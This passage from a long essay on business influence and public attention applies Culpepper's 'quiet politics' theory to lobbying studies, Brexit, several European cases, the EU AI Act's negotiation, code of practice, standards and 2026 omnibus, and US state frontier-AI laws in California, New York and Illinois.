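A loss of 50 points now looks like a gain of 30. Firms are most likely to moderate their demands in advance when they expect public opposition, so this error would hide some of the effect that Culpepper predicts. A firm can also exaggerate its demands as a bargaining tactic, which would make it look less successful than it was.

Dür and colleagues compared 251 of the positions that officials attributed to groups with documents the groups had submitted. The two agreed closely, so the officials had evidently understood what the groups asked for. The check can't show what the groups would have asked for if they had expected to win, or which proposals the Commission never made because firms had already objected. The researchers acknowledge that they measure success, which may be partly due to luck, rather than influence.

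Another problem is that impending defeat can cause publicity, because the losing side has a reason to seek it. Suppose firms are winning 70 of 100 private disputes and losing 30, and publicity has no effect on any of them. If firms go public in half of the disputes they are losing, 15 disputes become noisy and business loses all 15. It wins 70 of the remaining 85, or 82%. A researcher would find a strong relationship between attention and defeat, even though attention caused none of the defeats.

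If opponents also publicise half of the 70 disputes that firms are winning, the pattern disappears, and business wins 70% of both quiet and noisy disputes. Researchers therefore need to know who sought publicity and which side was ahead at the time. None of the large samples includes this information for each issue, so their results are better evidence of where business tends to lose than of how attention affects it.

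### Amendments from 2021

Detailed case studies can trace the order of events better than tests across many issues. Several researchers used such studies to revise the theory in a 2021 special issue of *Politics & Society*. In the introduction, Morgan and Ibsen propose that political actors create salience, that business influence depends on how united firms are, and that firms can use their structural power in public.

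Brexit is the main case for the second point. British business almost unanimously supported European Community membership in the 1975 referendum. In 2016 most of the largest firms and associations still wanted to remain, but the manufacturers JCB and Dyson cared more about markets elsewhere, and some hedge funds wanted to escape European regulation. Other firms stayed silent for fear of offending customers or politicians. Leave won with 52% of the vote.

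Morgan and Ibsen add that the government could not return Brexit to quiet politics after the referendum, although the terms of withdrawal required complex technical work. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, reportedly dismissed companies' concerns with an obscenity. The main business associations had lost the referendum and much of their standing as the voice of British firms.

Large firms lost on an issue that voters cared about intensely, as Culpepper would expect. But business was also divided, and a narrow result can't show which mattered more. Some details later became quiet again. The government had planned to replace the European safety mark on many products with a British one, and manufacturers complained about having to test their goods twice. In August 2023, with little public attention, the government said it would keep accepting the European mark indefinitely.

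Swiss firms stayed united even though their leadership changed greatly. In the 1960s and 1970s most senior managers were Swiss men who had studied law or economics in the country, and many were also army officers or active in local politics. Their successors are more international and spend less time on Swiss public life. Morgan and Ibsen argue that a shared interest in expanding abroad united the firms in a new way and made their threats to leave Switzerland more believable. These threats helped the firms defeat the inheritance tax, but not Minder's rules on pay.

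In Denmark, union members had sometimes rejected deals their leaders made privately with employers. To explain who made these deals, Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Larsen map who sat together on boards and other important bodies. Employers and unions from the export industries, especially manufacturing, were at the centre of the network. They wanted to hold down wages and other costs so that Danish goods stayed competitive abroad. Unions in construction and the public sector had little part in the negotiations but were expected to accept the results.

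The excluded unions could gain influence by making a deal controversial. When they succeeded, the metalworkers' union, Dansk Metal, sometimes left its alliance with employers and joined the rest of the labour movement. Culpepper contrasts this with the British banks, which stopped working together once the government was determined to reform them. In his view, public controversy can unite unions but divide firms, because a large firm can pursue its own interests without an organisation.

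Ireland and Hungary show how a government can protect its arrangements with business during a noisy period. Ireland relied on investment from American technology companies, and Hungary relied on investment from German car makers. In Hungary, Orbán's nationalist campaigns were increasingly about immigration. His government also helped Hungarian owners build up businesses that served the domestic market. Meanwhile, it worked with the car makers to train their employees, and this training promised higher wages.

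Irish governments kept corporate taxes low through the austerity that followed the financial crisis. Voters were angry, but mostly about bank debts and spending cuts. This fits Culpepper's theory quite well, since an election can be heated without voters paying attention to the rules that matter most to particular firms.

Irish tax policy eventually attracted public attention. In August 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government appealed, and parliament supported the appeal by 93 votes to 36. The European Union's highest court ruled against Ireland and Apple in 2024. The publicity did not turn Irish politicians against Apple, perhaps because many voters also believed that the country's jobs depended on such firms.

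### Culpepper's reply

Culpepper accepts that business has become less united and that structural power deserves more study. He cites Mark Mizruchi's argument that American firms drifted apart as unions, their common opponent, declined and as managers concentrated on shareholder value. He also thinks researchers should study individual companies more, because his own work, like much of the field, had focused on business associations.

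He agrees less with the claim that political actors create salience, because he thinks voters typically care about some issues, such as immigration and trade. Business also remains largely united on several of these issues, which recalls Smith's finding. Brexit combined immigration and trade, so on this account it was always likely to become noisy once politicians gave people a vote.

This reply preserves some of the theory's ability to predict, but Europe is an awkward example for it. The subject had always involved trade, yet few British voters ranked it high in 2014. An issue may have a normal range of prominence within which campaigners and events can move it. Researchers could test this by measuring the salience of many issues over several decades and comparing the variation between issues with the variation over time. Culpepper would be largely right if most of the variation were between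 issues, but if most of it were over time, the theory would need a better account of who makes issues prominent.

Culpepper is more worried about the press, because his theory relies on it to connect voters with governments. He reasons that even a newspaper owned by a large company has reporters who want a good story, so no firm can control all the coverage. But owners still have interests. Rupert Murdoch's company, for example, had fought with European regulators, and his British newspapers had long opposed the European Union.

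Public attention also restrains business less when people get different news. Culpepper points out that partisan outlets often cover different stories, as well as giving different accounts of the same one. He warns that this may harm democracy more than noisy populism does, since voters who have heard none of the same news can't easily hold a government to account.

In the earlier example, a legislator with a 2-point lead loses it when 5% of the electorate votes based on a rule and those voters split 70 to 30 against the firm. Now suppose half of these voters follow outlets that defend the firm, and they split evenly. The overall split becomes 60 to 40 against the firm, and her lead lasts until 10% of the electorate votes based on the rule. If the voters who follow those outlets instead support the firm 70 to 30, the two halves cancel out, and she keeps her lead no matter how much attention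 the rule gets.

Culpepper presents the influence business has gained from divided media as a subject for research and does not measure it. Fragmentation could also hurt a firm. An outlet that pursues one company for months may persuade enough of its audience to decide a party primary, because far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections.

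## The European Union's AI Act and its technical rules

Artificial intelligence is constantly in the news, but few readers could judge a rule on how to test a model. It therefore belongs in the "operating room" of Gormley's grid, where the public cares about the outcome and specialists settle the details. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It is a useful test of what firms can obtain under these conditions because work on the law has moved between very public and very private settings.

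The Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. General-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or screen applicants. The Commission's first proposal, published in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, contained no duties for the developers of such models.

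### The negotiation of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for strict rules on these models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, involve independent experts, and register their models in a public database.

Firms were lobbying over the Act by 2022. In a paper it gave European officials that year, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on the companies that put models to such uses. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, said that the law should regulate products and leave the underlying models alone. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President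 Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for general-purpose models, under which developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session of about 36 hours.

| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves (OpenAI) | They don't, but their developers have separate duties |
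| Codes of conduct, at first without penalties (France, Germany and Italy) | Binding duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Rules for products, not models (Mistral) | All developers must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and the most powerful models carry further duties |
| Exemptions for open-source models (Macron) | Exemption from most documentation, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" |

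*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, concludes that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations. That is fair compared with Parliament's version, but developers lost compared with the 2021 proposal or with what the three governments wanted. Dür and colleagues faced the same difficulty of choosing a baseline when they measured lobbyists' success in Brussels.

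The deal made news around the world, and the publicity probably made pure self-regulation harder to defend. Firms were also divided, since some associations of smaller companies wanted model developers to carry more of the burden. But AI seems to have played little part in the European election of June 2024, so the Act is a better test of the effect of press coverage than of salience in Culpepper's sense.

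Even in this public phase, some important choices were obscure. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and escapes the presumption. With 120 billion parameters it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵ and does not. Hardly any voter would have noticed if negotiators had added a zero to the threshold, although it would have spared every model then on the market.

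### The code of practice

Legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act so late that they left the rules for them underspecified, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A code of practice was meant to fill this gap. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it from September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants gave feedback.

Google complained to the Commission that developers were heavily outnumbered. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found in a joint investigation that developers nevertheless had better access. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, and nearly half of those on the reported list were American companies. Some 350 other organisations had to rely on crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance, voted on each other's,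 and couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, for that assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. On copyright, the second draft called for developers to carry out "due diligence" on data they got from others, while the third called for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

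The order of events is good evidence that lobbying mattered, though the experts may also have found the firms' argument convincing. The Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a fairly simple program can discriminate. Dawn reports that European officials denied watering down the code under industry pressure. The published version didn't restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it generally requires outside experts to evaluate the most powerful models, a kind of check the industry had resisted.

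The copyright dispute fits poorly with the idea that complexity alone protects firms. It is easy to understand why a writer would object to a company copying her book without asking, and writers and publishers had organisations to argue for them, yet successive drafts became less favourable to them. This may be partly because the dispute had moved from whether companies should ask to what counts as a reasonable effort.

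Some outsiders praised the process for including so many people, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that they found the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. A charity with one person working on the subject had to read each draft within days, while a large company could assign a lawyer and an engineer to every chapter. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending.

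The Commission also needed the firms' consent, because the code is voluntary. The companies knew that the Commission would be embarrassed if no large developer signed. The American government added to the pressure with a letter objecting to the draft.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

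Firms that had taken the same position when lobbying therefore made different choices once the text was final, much as British banks did after 2010. Meta's refusal suggests that the code still contained commitments that Meta didn't want to make. The company must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove its compliance without relying on the code.

### The standards committees

For high-risk systems, the Act leaves even more to specialists. For example, it requires that the risk remaining after a company takes precautions be "acceptable", but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that supply the details. A company that follows a standard approved by the Commission and listed in the Union's Official Journal can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law.

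Suppose a program for ranking job applicants recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women. A standard could set a maximum for that gap, or it could just require the company to measure the gap and record what it did about it. The second kind is easier for companies to follow and harder for an applicant to use in a complaint. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the joint committee writing the AI standards, has said that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

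Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who said they belonged to this committee, known as JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, although most of those firms had only one member.

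In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission cited the committee's own questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. This may conflict less with the campaigners' figure than it seems to. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, companies' share of the campaigners' sample would fall to 38%. Consultants don't have to reveal whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate.

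The number of people a company has on the committee matters because the committee works by consensus and its members come through national delegations. A multinational with offices in several countries can pay the membership fee in each and join several delegations. One expert described meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory where people from seven countries made much the same point, and all turned out to have the same line manager. Large companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft.

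Outsiders can't easily follow the committee's work, partly because the subject is difficult and partly because of rules that could be changed. The committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal who else took part in a meeting or whom they work for, and its working papers are supposed to stay within the standards bodies. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no record of members' employers. Even a reporter with expertise in machine learning would struggle to write about the committee. When American regulators wrote rules after Dodd-Frank, by contrast, researchers could at least count who had met them.

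The Commission defends the industry's central role on the grounds that writing the standards requires people who build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users. It also argues that AI developers could not take part at all if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. The Commission funds some of the opposition too, giving four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmentalists and trade unions a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards of every kind. The trade union confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and the small-firms body runs the working group on risk management.

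Firms have not got everything they wanted, either. According to Hallensleben, global companies would like European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. The Commission examined an international standard on managing AI and rejected it for one of the Act's main requirements, because the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with their detail and structure. Officials with technical knowledge don't need to defer to industry as much as ordinary legislators do.

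But the standards were late, and by February 2026 the Commission had not approved any for the Act. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* suggested that the Commission use the delay to write specifications itself in a more open process. The Commission said it had no such plan at that stage.

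### The omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a package to simplify the Union's digital laws. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the main duties on high-risk systems would have applied. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

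The official reasons were practical. The law firm CMS explains that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies could reasonably say that they couldn't prepare for a requirement while a committee was still deciding what it meant. The Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report for it had named the AI Act among the laws that held companies back.

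Critics call this capture by the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with firms' requests. Two associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the standards appeared. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the public register of AI systems, and the Commission proposed dropping registration for systems that companies themselves judged not to be high-risk. Google wanted to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems, and the Commission proposed allowing this more widely.

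The matches are close, but the comparison favours the critics' case because it starts from changes the Commission proposed and so includes few of the demands the Commission ignored. Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act, and later complained that the omnibus "falls significantly short". The comparison also stops at the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the member states could change. The final law gives the associations less than they had asked for, because it sets fixed dates and the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

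Data on access and money partly support the critics. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops on the omnibus came from companies and nine from civil society organisations. The 23 technology companies and associations with the largest lobbying budgets together declare €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. The two campaign groups put the figure for the whole digital industry at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Firms declare these amounts themselves, and the totals cover lobbying on everything from data protection to app stores, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act.

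Academic work on the subject is still new. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies influence AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they don't measure the extent of capture, and a set of articles about influence can't show how often companies tried and failed to exert it.

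Firms wanted a delay, and their best argument for one was that the standards committee, where they hold many of the seats, was late. That is a reason to suspect obstruction, but a large committee working by consensus on new questions would probably have been slow anyway. The Commission had also sent the committee's drafts back with criticisms.

### Why one harm got a ban

The law that postponed these duties also added two prohibitions. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

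The Commission had not proposed either ban in November 2025. Around the turn of the year, people on X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs, and the images spread across the platform. Governments in several countries reacted within days, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X. Parliament and the member states then added the bans to a bill that was already moving quickly because of the August deadline.

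This supports the view that easily understood harms attract rules while technical duties slip, but less strongly than it appears to, because the harms that the postponed duties address are also easy to understand. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities, relying partly on a flawed algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The remedy is the complicated part. A legislator can explain a ban on using AI to undress people in one sentence, while a duty to manage risk and check data needs a standard before anyone knows what it requires.

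The bans also cost business much less. Few companies make money from such images, and none of the large developers would want to defend them in public. The high-risk duties would have affected employers, banks, insurers and manufacturers across the Union, many of whom wanted more time. A simple rule that was expensive for all of them might not have passed so easily. Separating the two explanations would require a technical duty that cost firms little or a simple ban that cost them a lot, and the omnibus contains no clear example of either.

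Even a simple ban leaves some technical questions open. An app sold for undressing people is an obvious target, but regulators will have a harder time deciding whether the maker of a general image generator has done enough to stop people from using it that way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) says that the omnibus also significantly expanded the supervisory powers of the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act.

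For companies that signed the code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to it. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. The signatories also have a joint taskforce with the AI Office to agree on how to apply the code, so they will keep helping to interpret their own obligations.

The Commission's use of its power to fine may depend as much on the American government as on European voters. LobbyControl writes that in March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a different digital law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The Ombudsman's inquiry into the standards committee was still open in May, when she wrote to von der Leyen to arrange a meeting about it.

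## American state laws on frontier AI

While the European Union was working out its rules, the US Congress passed no general law on the most powerful AI models, so states wrote their own. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois took up similar bills one after another, as AI became more familiar to voters. If public attention limits business power, the later laws should be harder on frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

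### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The operations threshold was ten times the one at which Europe's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

California's vetoed AI bill was meant to stop people from using the models it covered for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely, according to a clause quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. They would also have needed a written safety plan and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation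 led to harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. This threat to investment was fairly weak, because a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it did business in California.

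Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. In August 2024 legislators removed a planned state agency from it and barred the state from seeking penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill.

Polls that described the bill differently gave opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused a catastrophe without taking appropriate precautions. In late August, 70% of respondents were in favour. The poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and a risk that jobs would leave the state. In response, 28% were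 in favour and 46% against.

The institute's question mentioned no costs. The Chamber's question was more misleading, because few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model and legislators were removing the agency from the bill. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill before the interviewer described it, so the polls measured reactions to two descriptions. They contain no evidence that anyone would have voted on the issue.

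The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could make people feel safer than they were, because smaller models could prove just as dangerous. The companies had lost in the legislature, where most members faced re-election. Newsom could not run for governor again, so Californian voters had little means of punishing him for the veto.

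### Disclosure in California and New York

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required companies to disclose information. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers and lets companies and the public report safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

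SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. It therefore focuses on the largest companies even more than SB 1047, which Newsom had rejected for that focus. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's duties before training and its liability for harm. During the summer, legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030.

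*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report on the blog meetrajeshwar, describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they followed the European code of practice or had agreed to federal testing. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, and OpenAI and Meta welcomed it afterwards.

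New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to decide on the bill. She opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, as City & State New York (2025) reports. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She negotiated with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was by then also running for Congress. Hochul complained in a memorandum that the legislature's text imposed broad obligations "without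 adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The legislators kept some of what they had passed. Developers in New York must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists additions on ownership disclosure and regulatory oversight, and the state's Department of Financial Services may write further rules. But the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result.

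The New York case fits Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fairly well. Legislators passed a strict bill in a public vote, and most of the weakening happened in private talks with the governor's office. It isn't clear how much the companies caused this, since the governor may have had her own reasons to want the same rules as California.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the main text of SB 315 on 11 May 2026, and by 27 May both chambers had passed it, the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call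 this a significant step beyond the other two states and note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

The bill passed quickly after months of hearings and private negotiation. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in the talks. Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that also required companies to publish plans for protecting children from chatbots. She dropped it because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Anthropic had supported the stricter bill, so at least one developer was not seeking the weakest available text.

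The companies' trade associations fought SB 315 over the audits. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who spoke for a coalition of start-ups, said the audits broke a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Schweikert writes that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

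Legislators changed the text substantially in ten days, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. Schweikert says the state's emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the non-profit Secure AI asked for or recommended the amendments, but does not attribute particular clauses to them.

The first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have started the audits in 2027 and let the state see the auditor's report with only the redactions federal law required. Under the final *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company may also redact trade secrets and anything that could harm its cybersecurity or public safety, even in the copy the state requests. The company may also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

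Other amendments made the audits more credible. The first draft contained almost nothing about who could be an auditor, and the Republican leader in the Senate complained that his neighbour would qualify. The final act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, bars those with a financial interest in the company, and forbids the company to make payment depend on the result. A company can follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois act only if that rule also requires equivalent audits, a condition that was not in the first draft.

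On the day of the Senate vote, a final *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted two sentences on who is responsible when someone modifies another company's model. Those sentences would have exempted the original developer and covered the modifier if it met the thresholds itself. Kudon's start-ups and any company that lets others download its models have a large stake in that question, and few voters could have known it was unsettled.

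### Verifiers for California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which California approves "independent verification organisations" to assess AI models, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its author. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported both laws.

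AI safety groups supported California's SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill. Dean Ball, a Fathom fellow, had proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers accept private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. An early version of SB 813 offered a similar exchange. The bill's title still referred to a state AI standards commission when the Senate passed it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, but the signed law puts an existing agency in charge.

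| | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Changes in drafting | Firms' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California, vetoed 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training, yearly audits, no unreasonably risky release | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | State agency and most penalties before harm removed | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously for, after changes; Musk for |
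| **SB 53**, California, 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework and model reports, incidents within 15 days | $1 million | Audits from 2030 removed | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Meta lobbied, then welcomed it |
| **RAISE Act**, New York, 2025, amended 2026 | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, incidents within 72 hours, ownership disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million | Penalties cut by 90%; ban on unreasonably risky release removed | OpenAI and Anthropic for the final version |
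| **SB 315**, Illinois, 2026 | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, incidents within 72 hours, yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits delayed a year, more redaction, stricter rules for auditors | OpenAI and Anthropic for; trade associations against |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405**, California, 2026 | Developers who volunteer; AI auditors | Outside verification; register of auditors | None for developers who stay out of SB 813 | Planned commission gave way to an existing agency | Anthropic for both; trade associations against SB 813 |

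### Rules firms accepted and rules firms wrote

State laws passed after California's SB 53 are stricter than that law, but weaker than SB 1047 or the bill New York's legislature passed. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, repeat offenders face higher fines, and Illinois made audits compulsory. Those audits will begin in 2028, whereas California's legislature had wanted them from 2026. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a first fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual sales, while the maximum fine under Europe's AI Act is at least €15 million.

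The audit requirements are the best evidence that public attention forced companies to accept rules they had fought. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits, but two years later testified for Illinois's SB 315. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York's bill had a similar provision but lost it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Illinois politicians evidently thought that supporting their state's bill would earn them some credit with the public. More than fifty representatives, including the Republican leader, added their names to it on the day the House voted.

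Several other provisions are ones the companies might have written themselves. Each developer writes its own framework, and the audit and fines mostly concern whether it has followed that framework. It can relax the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A system card, the document developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the required report. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the laws partly made their existing practice compulsory for competitors too.

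Liability may matter more to the companies than any of this. SB 1047 tied its largest penalties to harm, whereas the later laws mainly punish a failure to publish, report or follow a plan. The Illinois act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights alone, so the companies gained no new protection from lawsuits. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, a blog post relying on another website, reports that OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to protect AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm. If so, OpenAI failed to get the protection it wanted even while it was helping to shape SB 315.

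Each account is probably right about a different decision. Public concern made it hard for a large Democratic state to pass no law, and the developers used their access to influence which law it passed. The developers also had a reason to support these laws that had little to do with voters. Moore's sources in the Illinois capitol said the industry preferred matching state laws to a patchwork, and the leading developers wanted a single federal law most of all. A shared state text could serve as a draft for Congress, which was considering whether to override state laws.

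The sequence is an imperfect test of Culpepper's theory because public attention to AI is different from public attention to a particular bill. SB 1047 set off an international debate and failed. SB 315 was stricter than SB 53 and passed in sixteen days, probably without most Illinois residents hearing of it. Business was also more divided by 2026. Two of the largest developers sided with legislators who wanted audits, which made it easier for those legislators to ignore trade associations' objections.

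### A ballot proposal on chatbots and children

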